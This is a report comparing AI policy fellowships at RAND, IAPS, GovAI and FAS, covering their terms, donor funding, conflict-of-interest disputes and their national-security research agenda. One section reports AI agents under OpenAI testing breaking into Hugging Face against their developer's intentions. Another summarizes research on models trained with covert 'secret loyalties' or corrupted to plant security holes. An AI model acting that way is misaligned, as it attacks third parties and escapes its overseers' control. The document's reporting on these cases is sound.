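### The four programs compared

The table uses the latest published terms for each program, which for RAND date from May 2026.

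| | RAND | IAPS, Spring 2027 | GovAI in Washington, Winter 2027 | FAS, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Typically six months, renewable up to three years | 12 weeks, with possible extension | 12 weeks | Five months |
| Pay | $40,000–$200,000, probably per year | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | $21,000 | $5,000 |
| Hours | Full- or part-time | Full-time, with few exceptions | Full-time, with few exceptions | About five a week |
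| Citizenship or residence | Must be able to get a US or UK security clearance | Right to work in the US for the Washington track; remote work from many countries | Right to work in the US | No rule listed |
| Expected product | Research in CAST's areas | Publishable research or practical policy work | Report, article, op-ed or similar | Policy memo with a plan for adoption |

RAND is the only one of the four programs with a security clearance rule, which normally excludes permanent residents. The shorter programs can accept them, but without citizenship these fellows normally cannot go on to US national security jobs that require a clearance.

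The programs also differ in how much time they give fellows. Twelve full-time weeks at IAPS or GovAI come to about 480 hours, more than four times what FAS asks for. A RAND fellow who works full-time for three years would have more than ten times as many hours as an IAPS or GovAI fellow. Long projects, such as building a new dataset on chip smuggling or interviewing dozens of officials, are much easier to fit into the RAND fellowship. A short program works better for a narrow question with a deadline, such as a response to a draft regulation, or for adding to research that a mentor has already begun.

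## Who pays for the fellowships, and the dispute over donors

A RAND fellow who earned the top stipend for three years would cost $600,000 before insurance. Open Philanthropy is the largest known donor to the AI work of both RAND and IAPS. Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Critics have argued since 2023 that this investment gives Open Philanthropy an improper stake in the policies its grantees work on.

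### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

Open Philanthropy made at least seven AI-related gifts to RAND between April 2023 and September 2025, worth $42 million in total.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a center for China studies |
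| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to evaluate AI systems |

The first gift has the clearest link to the fellowship. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, says on its page *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* that the gift is to support fellowships and research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy described the April 2024 gift in almost the same words.

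Matheny spread the October 2023 money more widely, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* gives an identical list of uses for a gift a quarter of the size, including a "new" China center that was by then at least a year and a half old. Good Ventures may have reused the old text, so the 2025 list is weak evidence of how that money was used. The July 2024 gift, which has the same title in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, probably had similar uses.

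The August 2024 gift is the only one that Matheny allocated to the fellowship's host center as a whole, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Open Philanthropy gave the Canary gift for aולnamed project, Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. That gift would pay for fellows only if they worked on the project. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the grantmaker's description, does not mention Matheny's discretion.

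Open Philanthropy has separately supported RAND's biosecurity work, but published figures for that gift differ. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's October 2023 investigation, reported a gift of $10 million in May 2023. By May 2024, Open Philanthropy listed the amount as $14 million. Politico also put the 2023 total for AI and biosecurity at more than $15 million, which fits a biosecurity gift of $10 million at that time. Open Philanthropy most likely added $4 million later and updated its page. If so, the correct total is $14 million, and adding the two figures together would count $10 million twice.

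Some of the biosecurity money may have reached fellows too. Matheny set part of it aside for training people in biosecurity, and the RAND fellowship covered that field as well as AI.

### How a discretionary gift works

With a discretionary gift, a program officer at Open Philanthropy recommends an amount, Open Philanthropy awards it to RAND, and Matheny decides how to use it. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended at least four of the seven AI gifts. Open Philanthropy published Matheny's choices but not how much money went to each.

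Matheny has real freedom in how he uses any single gift, but somewhat less over the whole series, because Open Philanthropy could have withheld the $10.5 million it offered six months later if it had disliked how he used the first $5.5 million. There is no evidence that it ever pressed him on how to spend the money.

RAND's accounts do not show which gifts pay for the fellowships. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 separate gifts that donors restricted from gifts they did not. Unrestricted money stays in that category even if RAND's managers choose a purpose for it. An unrestricted gift that Matheny sets aside for fellowships can therefore look the same in the accounts as one he spends on building repairs.

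RAND lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a source of unrestricted gifts for that year. It lists Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds work on AI risk, as a donor of directed gifts. RAND reports only that each gave at least $100,000, not the exact amounts.

Open Philanthropy made four of its AI awards to RAND, worth $24 million, in RAND's 2024 fiscal year, but RAND recorded only $3.8 million in contributions without donor restrictions that year. RAND must have recorded most of the $24 million in another year, as restricted gifts, or under contracts and grants. In any of these cases, the accounts don't show what Matheny spent on fellows.

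RAND's stipends run from $40,000 to $200,000, so the first $5.5 million would pay for at most 27 to 137 fellow-years, assuming RAND spent all of it on stipends. Four of the gifts, worth $21 million in total, list the training program as one of their uses. On the same assumption, they would pay for at most 105 to 525 fellow-years.

The real number is certainly lower, because RAND has overheads and the same gifts also paid for research and, in two cases, for a graduate school and a China center. But the calculation suggests that money was not the main limit on the fellowship's size. Stipends for 20 fellows, at an average of $100,000 a year, would cost $2 million a year, and $21 million would cover that for ten years.

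### IAPS and its main funder

Open Philanthropy has made three known grants to IAPS, totaling about $15.3 million. The first, in January 2024, was for $2.9 million, as originally published in Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy & Strategy — General Support*. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* lists a second grant of $828,049. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists the third, made a year later, of $11.5 million over two years.

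The 2025 grant is for general support, so IAPS can spend it on researchers, rent or fellows. As with RAND, the share that goes to the fellowship is not public, but the total for stipends is easier to estimate because IAPS publishes its rates and expected cohort size. Stipends for the 45 places in Spring 2027 would total $810,000 if all went to ordinary Fellows, $1.08 million if all went to Senior Fellows, and about $906,000 if the proportion of Senior Fellows were the same as in 2026.

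That is nearly double the roughly $490,000 that the 28 fellows of the 2026 cohort would have received at the rates then offered. It is also about 16 percent of one year of the current Open Philanthropy grant. The full cost is higher, because IAPS also pays for the Washington trip, healthcare benefits, coaching staff and up to $135,000 in extra stipends if everyone works in Washington or London. Even so, the fellowship is probably a minor part of IAPS's budget unless IAPS starts running several large cohorts a year.

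Tallinn is a smaller donor to both think tanks. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how his 2025 gifts were decided. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant organization. Tallinn chose how much weight to give each evaluator, software combined the estimates, and he could adjust the result. The resulting recommendations were $1,022,000 for TASP and $572,000 for IAPS.

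More than half of Tallinn's recommended gift to IAPS, $300,000, was a matching pledge, which he pays only if other donors give too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these pledges partly to make organizations less dependent on a single source. IAPS relies heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose current grant is worth about $5.8 million a year, ten times Tallinn's recommended gift.

Many organizations in this field share donors. The same round included recommendations of $756,000 for GovAI, most of it as a matching pledge, and $336,000 for The Future Society, which supervises some IAPS fellows. It also included a recommendation of $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the right-of-center think tanks that GovAI mentions to applicants. Tallinn's money therefore doesn't go only to groups on one side of American politics.

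IAPS's ban on money from for-profit companies is clear but narrow. It would stop Anthropic from paying for a fellow, but not a philanthropist who owns Anthropic shares. IAPS also refuses any money that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. That rule could cover the philanthropist, but IAPS decides when it applies.

RAND does not ban corporate money, relying instead on internal rules meant to stop any funder from changing its research results. In fiscal 2025, $2.9 million of its $469.7 million in revenue came from the private sector, and its clients included a Dutch arm of Microsoft.

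### The donors' stake in AI companies

Politico's investigation made the most detailed conflict-of-interest argument. Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic that Tallinn led in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

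These ties would matter most if the policies that Open Philanthropy's grantees supported made the companies more valuable. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that requiring a license to develop advanced AI could have this effect. Only a few companies would have the resources to comply, she said, so newcomers would find it harder to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

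Moskovitz replied that any returns from his Anthropic shares would go back into philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same safety reasons that motivated his grants. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the organization, its funders or its grantees. He said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, with no shares in return, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also disputed Raji's economic argument, saying that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources and leave alone smaller firms with less dangerous systems.

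Levine and Raji can both be right, because they have different competitors in mind. A startup that makes a modest medical chatbot might gain if OpenAI needed a license and the startup did not. A startup that wanted to build a rival to OpenAI's best model would need the license too, and would have less money for lawyers and safety testers. The second kind of startup threatens Anthropic's share price more, so Levine's reply does not refute Raji's objection.

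The claim that Anthropic wanted licensing, the policy that was supposed to enrich Moskovitz, is weaker. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners." Altman supported it, but Politico did not report that Moskovitz owned shares in OpenAI. His known investment was in Anthropic.

None of the critics produced evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy acted for profit. They did not need it to show a conflict of interest, which exists whenever someone's interests could distort their judgment, whether or not they do. Levine therefore denied a more serious charge than most of the critics made. Moskovitz's pledge also removes only part of the problem, because a philanthropist who plans to give away all his money may still want more to give.

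### Fellows in Congress

The ethics experts Politico quoted worried mainly about placement fellows. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, and by October 2023 Horizon was paying fellows in the offices of several senators who were working on AI bills.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues that their funder has a policy interest in. He also said they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might benefit. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He thought the use of Horizon as an intermediary suggested an attempt to hide the source of the money, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy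 experts through a foundation that only looked independent.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the program did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon was a separate legal entity. Both pointed out that other organizations pay for congressional technology fellows.

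The record only partly supports these replies. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. That falls short of a test of belief, but it showed applicants what the funder cared about. Zwetsloot also did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

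The senators' offices mostly replied that elected members and their permanent staff made the decisions. A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal would not say whether his Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was working on his licensing plan.

Stretton's rule would make little difference to the research fellowships at RAND and IAPS, because those fellows have no official role in drafting bills and nobody expects a think tank to avoid every subject its donors care about. Skaggs's demand for disclosure does apply to these fellowships. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, but an official reading a fellow's paper cannot easily find out which donor paid that fellow's stipend.

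### RAND and the licensing proposal

Politico's most specific evidence about RAND was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. On April 19, 2023, Alstott sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's creator. He said about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it. He stressed that the plan was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. Open Philanthropy made its first $5.5 million gift to RAND that month.

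Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, confirmed the email and said Alstott had asked for discretion because the plan was not final. He said the gifts had not affected RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis.

The gift probably did not produce the plan, because Alstott had already written it and shown it to dozens of staffers by the middle of the month in which Open Philanthropy made the gift. More likely, Open Philanthropy chose to support an institution whose leading AI experts already shared many of its concerns. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post later that year.

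RAND's guidelines can stop a donor from changing a paper's conclusions, but they offer little protection against a donor funding more work by people with a certain outlook, which also changes what policymakers in Washington hear. Critics such as Raji were as worried about neglected subjects, including bias and privacy, as about any particular finding.

Hiday's explanation of the secrecy is also incomplete, because an unfinished plan can still shape opinion, and 40 staffers is a large audience for a private draft. Alstott kept it from the public, so people who disagreed could not criticize it while those staffers were reading it.

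Open Philanthropy provides a small share of RAND's overall funding. Its AI awards to RAND peaked at $24 million in fiscal 2024, less than 5 percent of RAND's total revenue and investment gains of about $511 million that year. Federal agencies supplied roughly 70 percent of RAND's revenue the following year. If Open Philanthropy stopped giving, RAND would survive easily, but the center that hosts the fellowship might have to shrink.

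IAPS would be in more trouble if it lost its main donor. Its position is closer to that of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants and, according to Politico, got almost all its funding from that donor. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that it kept complete discretion over its research and recommendations. That may well be true of both organizations, but an organization that could not pay its staff without a particular donor has more reason to avoid annoying that donor.

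### Matheny and Muehlhauser at Anthropic

In September 2023, Matheny became one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company created the trust so that people who do not profit from its success would have a say in how it is run. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the project, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust gains the power over time to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the members from any financial interest in the company.

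Politico presented the seat as another link between RAND, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Hiday replied that Matheny's role had been reviewed for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee." That is a good answer to the charge that he might make money. But Matheny was also helping to oversee a company while recommending rules it would have to follow, and those two roles could conflict even if he did not stand to profit from his decisions.

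Matheny left the trust in December 2023, after about three months. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the company's explanation that he wanted to preempt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Politico published a further report that month, on RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI, but Anthropic did not mention the press coverage.

Muehlhauser's position received less attention, though it bears more directly on the fellowship. He was on Anthropic's board in October 2023, when Open Philanthropy made the $10.5 million gift he had recommended. Part of that gift went to RAND's training program. He was therefore helping to govern an AI company while choosing which think tanks should receive money to study AI policy.

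He left Anthropic's board in 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to the company's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. He and Matheny had both given up their formal roles at Anthropic by the time he recommended the May 2025 gift.

### The share transfer and the stock listing

Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to charity in 2025. Until then, the public had only his promise to give away the returns. The transfer removed the simplest version of the charge, that policies supported by his grantees might make him richer. It does not resolve that charge for the gifts of 2023 and 2024. A charity that holds Anthropic shares also has a financial interest in the company, since it has more to give away when the share price rises.

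Anthropic then listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A listing makes it easier for a charity to end a conflict of interest, because it can sell its shares on the open market. Until it sells, however, a new AI law could change the value of its holdings within minutes.

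The listing may matter more for who the next donors are. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Most of that money may go to causes such as global health, but a tiny fraction would be enough to transform AI policy research. One-tenth of 1 percent would be $40 million a year, almost as much as all seven gifts to RAND combined.

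Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. The fellowships could soon be an example. In 2023, critics targeted an outside investor with a stake in a young company, but the next large donor to a think tank that writes about AI regulation could be one of Anthropic's founders.

IAPS's ban on corporate money would not exclude such a gift, because a founder is an individual donor, but IAPS would have to decide whether the gift might compromise its independence. It may face that choice soon. If its current two-year grant began when Open Philanthropy awarded it, the money will run out in April 2027, during the next cohort's fellowship.

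## Why the work centres on national security

Open Philanthropy funded AI policy research because it worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Much of the resulting work at RAND and IAPS has been about national security, which only partly overlaps with that worry. A terrorist using AI to design a virus is a concern for both. A Chinese company buying American chips is mainly a national security concern, and is relevant to catastrophe only because of what the company might later build.

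### The subjects and the people

Four of CAST's eight research areas are plainly about threats: bioresilience, mirror biology, AIxBio and AI security. The other four, which include compute and energy, could serve almost any purpose, but RAND presents the whole center as helping decision-makers "navigate global emerging threats." None of the eight is mainly about discrimination, privacy, copyright or jobs. RAND has advertised a job leading CAST's engagement with the White House, regulatory agencies, the intelligence community and other national governments, which gives some idea of the center's intended audience. Congress is not on that list, though someone else at CAST may deal with it.

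IAPS tells applicants that the key policy fields for fellows' projects include chip export controls, verification technology and AI-enabled cyberattacks. It lists its four featured 2026 mentors' specialties as national security, verification, international governance and compute policy. Its own research has a similar emphasis. Of 20 publications on a recent list, five are about chips or the agency that controls their export, and about as many are about cyberattacks and other threats to computer systems. The list also includes *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, on how well people can follow a model's written reasoning.

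The fellows' backgrounds also fit the focus on national security. Judging by their IAPS biographies, 12 of the 28 fellows in the 2026 cohort had worked in defense, intelligence or diplomacy, including eight of the ten Senior Fellows but only four of the other 18. Three of the 12 are borderline. Hanyu Chwe invested in startups for In-Q-Tel, the venture capital partner of the US national security agencies, Keaton Lee is an engineer on national security satellites, and Gabriela Ramos is a diplomat better known for her work at international organizations. Without them the count is nine, or about a third.

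The rest of the cohort had more varied backgrounds. Michael Endrias had worked for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, and David Veldran had worked on AI and the workforce at the American Enterprise Institute. The biographies also mostly describe fellows' earlier work rather than their research during the fellowship.

### Controlling chips

Companies train the most advanced AI systems on thousands of specialized chips. On its *Compute Policy* page, IAPS compares the computing power they provide to oil and steel, as a resource that gives countries strategic power. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because officials can count them and sellers have to ship them. Under US export controls, a company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to certain countries.

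A license is only useful if BIS can tell whether the buyer complies with it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) divides the task into checking where the chips are, who has them and what they are used for. A trusted server can check location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing could not answer a Singapore server fast enough. The method does not work while the chip is still in a box. Inspectors could visit instead, which is expensive, or ask for a live video tour, which a smuggler might fake with AI.

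A Chinese company can get around export controls by smuggling chips or by renting ones that stay in another country. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, notes that the controls have recently expanded to cover this kind of remote access.

A fellow working on chips in 2026 might have started with the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. In January the Trump administration agreed to license its sale to China under certain conditions. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, one was that the seller certify that its sales to China were less than half of the chip's US sales. IAPS thought even this many chips would dramatically improve China's capabilities. The fellow would have to work out what limit would be low enough, how much revenue American companies would lose, and how BIS could check the seller's figures. The administration requested $450 million for BIS in the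 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar doubts this would fully close the agency's resource gap. A plan that needs hundreds of new inspectors is therefore unlikely to succeed.

### Protecting a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which encode what it can do. They can be copied like any other file. A thief who gets them has the model without having paid for the data, chips and research that went into it, and can remove its safeguards. In a 2024 report, RAND set out what it would take to protect weights from attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded government operations. The report describes 38 distinct ways to attack and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

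A company's know-how is harder to guard than its model weights, which can be kept on a few secure servers, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to this problem. It notes that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen technique can save a rival many chips. An employee could reveal such a technique by accident in a conference talk.

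The two lowest levels amount to ordinary good practice. The two highest could require isolated buildings with shielding against stray electronic signals, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't say which level of protection a company should choose. That leaves a fellow to work out how much protection the government should require and how much it should provide. Strict vetting might exclude foreign researchers the companies depend on. Limiting which employees can see secrets helps protect them from spies, but it also slows research, including research on safety, because colleagues can't share what they know.

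### Checking an agreement on compute

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody could widely release a powerful new model before testing whether it would help people build weapons of mass destruction. Neither government would want to be the only one that complied. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how each could check whether the other was complying. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out hobbyists and most university labs.

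Inspectors would need to establish that a country had described its declared computing accurately and was not doing more in secret. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. If a data center used much more electricity than its declared work required, inspectors would know to ask what the rest was for. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

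Governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but these might fail if only a few loyal employees knew about a violation. The technical methods still need a lot of research. A device that can check a model might also be used to steal it, a risk the country under inspection would take seriously.

A fellow would have to find a combination that both governments might accept, and decide what should happen if the evidence is ambiguous. Choosing the rule is also hard. A cap on the amount of computing is relatively easy to check but may not prevent the harm that worried the negotiators. Some rules may be unattainable. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that detailed rules on AI inside mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

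Avellar suggests that checks developed to enforce export controls could later help monitor international agreements, so the same engineering could serve either rivalry or cooperation.

### Reasons for the focus

The federal bodies with relevant powers are mostly in the executive branch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names the Commerce, Treasury and State departments, the National Security Agency and several others, and finds that no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or making decisions about their release. Think tanks can help officials who are still working out how to divide these responsibilities.

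The executive branch can also act quickly. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. *After Mythos*, a 2026 IAPS memo by Rosen and Covino, directs nearly all of its advice to the White House and federal agencies, and only one of its ten recommendations mentions Congress. Covino had been a fellow in the first IAPS cohort.

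This is a good reason to write for the executive branch, but a weaker reason to write about security. Federal agencies also enforce laws against discrimination and consumer fraud, and a think tank could advise them on biased hiring software. But presidents have unusually wide discretion over national security, so a persuasive memo on that subject has a better chance of becoming policy.

Another reason is that some of the evidence about foreign spies and chip smugglers is classified. Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, to collect such evidence on AI and share it with other agencies and with companies. RAND's fellows must be able to get a security clearance, which could eventually let them see it. Working without classified evidence can limit research, as it did when Baker and colleagues left the three methods that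 rely on people out of their table of selected research challenges, partly because their work was unclassified. But the need for classified evidence is a better argument for training future officials than for publishing more reports, since public reports can't use it.

Security arguments also appeal to both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, heard testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others on the dangers of AI. Romney said it "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the 2023 licensing framework. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how Trump administration officials became interested in clamping down on AI risks after companies warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could undermine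 the security of critical infrastructure. A report on biased hiring software would probably not have had the same effect on them.

However, opponents of regulation can use security arguments just as well. Baker and colleagues write that technology lobbyists seem to have persuaded Congress against strict safety rules by arguing that such rules would let China take the lead from America. Senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. A think tank that spends years telling Congress how much the lead over China matters may be helping the lobbyists make their case.

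### Are present harms crowded out?

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who criticized licensing, told Politico in 2023 that the network's concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." She feared it would distract lawmakers from the ways AI was already spreading bias and misinformation, threatening copyright and weakening privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, called the talk of catastrophe "speculative science fiction." He wanted to know what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true.

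RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks while they consider other effects of AI. Venkatasubramanian answered that Congress has very little attention to give to technology, and might act once and then move on. Hiday was talking about analysts' time and Venkatasubramanian about legislators' time. RAND can hire separate people to study pandemics and privacy, but that doesn't give senators more time to consider both.

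The programs' recent work supports the critics on the choice of subjects. None of the 20 IAPS publications and none of CAST's research areas is mainly about bias, privacy or copyright. RAND is large enough to study those subjects in other departments, so Hiday's reply could be true of RAND as a whole but not of the center that hosts the fellowship. IAPS is much smaller, so it has less room to study both kinds of harm.

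The charge of science fiction has held up less well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IAPS calls this the first known case of an AI system going against its developer's intentions, picking a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish. Cyberattacks by AI have become a present harm too. The incident partly answers Venkatasubramanian's question about what the claims rested on, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

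Congress also considered other security bills. In 2026 IAPS wrote about the Remote Access Security Act, which concerns rented chips, and the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. But IAPS chose which bills to write about, so these two are poor evidence that Congress has neglected everything else.

### Does the work feed rivalry with China?

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, a 2024 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes a different charge, that think tanks aligned with effective altruism are pushing a hawkish agenda by presenting AI as a new arms race. Its main example is CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny founded, which it credits with guiding the chip controls of October 2022. The fellows had no part in those controls, which came before either fellowship existed. But RAND and IAPS share CSET's main donor and many of its interests, so it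 is fair to ask whether their later work fits the article's description.

Some of the work centres on national security. An entry in IAPS's *Research and News* argues that the United States needs stronger chip controls if it wants to be serious about "outcompeting China in AI." In 2026 IAPS recommended a ban on remote access to controlled chips and tighter limits on H200 exports. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), an IAPS report, opens with an imagined Chinese plot in 2028, in which spies corrupt an American coding model so that it plants security holes in banks and military systems.

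But IAPS has also worked on ways for the US to cooperate with China. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular talks modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information about risks, notify each other of AI incidents and review them afterwards. When the two governments agreed to set up a notification mechanism, IAPS published a memo on how to get it working quickly, including a standard template for messages.

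Karson Elmgren, who had worked at RAND and CSET, also went to China in April 2026 to discuss the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes six days of conference talks and private meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, and argues that common cause on such risks is "not a concession."

RAND's publications also vary in how hawkish they are. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) finds that export controls can buy time but may not contain AI permanently. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might not need bans on whole countries if it could verify how foreign buyers used its chips.

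Jacobin's charge is therefore about half right for these two think tanks. IAPS wants the United States to stay ahead of China and also to talk to it, and the first aim could easily undermine the second. A Chinese official might wonder why an institute that wants to cut off Chinese companies' chips is also asking for frank reports of Chinese AI accidents. Still, rivals sometimes cooperate on shared dangers, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It is much harder to tell whether the think tanks' work has made relations with China better or worse, and their publications can't settle that question.

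### Could security measures concentrate power?

More recently, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) has argued that security measures such as export controls and restricted releases could give too much power to a few companies and US agencies, while doing little to repair the weak computer systems that make cyberattacks so damaging.

The programs have done some work on concentration of power. Banerjee, who wrote about AI integrity as an IAPS fellow and then joined the staff, lists the prevention of "AI-driven power centralization" among his research interests. His report with Aarne covers "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a model to work covertly for them whatever its users ask. They discuss foreign governments at length, but they also list insiders as a threat. An executive who gave a government's AI system a secret loyalty to himself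 would use the same method as a Chinese spy, and an audit of the training data might catch either. The security framing may even help prevent concentration of power, because policymakers in Washington are easier to persuade about Chinese sabotage than about sabotage by American executives.

Aarne is setting up an IAPS team on institutional resilience, and Severin Field, a 2026 fellow, contributed to a forthcoming report on democratic oversight of AI. At RAND, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action under an AI agreement, so that no single government could use the inspection system to shut down a rival's chips. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organizations check whether people could take decisions back from AI.

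IAPS has also worked on the weak computer systems that concern the Stimson Center. It has proposed federal pilot programs in which AI would test the defenses of public utilities and hospitals, which often can't afford to do this themselves. The Stimson Center's worry about powerful agencies applies better to Rosen and Covino's memo, which would give the intelligence agencies a larger role in tracking AI and protecting the companies that build it. None of the memo's ten recommendations would create outside oversight of how the agencies used that role.

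## What fellows produce

Fellows' work on chips, model weights and verification takes many forms. Anyone can download a long report, but only a few congressional aides may ever see a fellow's comments on a draft bill.

### Products and readers

IAPS fellows' projects can involve briefings, proposals, policy research, workshops, technical guidelines or reviews of draft legislation. RAND mentions policy briefs, research memos, literature reviews and short-notice analysis in an advertisement for AI policy residents. Fellows at the same center probably help with some of that work.

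The table sorts the main products by who reads them and who normally checks them first.

| Product | Main readers | Usual check before release | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Officials, companies, researchers | The think tank's own review or feedback | Yes |
| Working paper | Researchers and officials who want early results | Approval to circulate, perhaps without peer review | Yes |
| Academic paper | Researchers | Reviewers for a journal or conference | Yes |
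| Commentary or short perspective | People facing a particular decision | Colleagues or an outside editor | Yes |
| Memo, briefing or comments on a draft bill | One office or committee | A mentor or colleague | Rarely |
| Workshop | Invited officials and experts | None, unless the organizers publish something | Rarely |
| Technical guidelines | Engineers and regulators | The body that issues them | Usually |

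A private memo can influence a decision more than a report does, because the official who receives it may have asked for it. It may also get less scrutiny, especially if the official wants it the next day.

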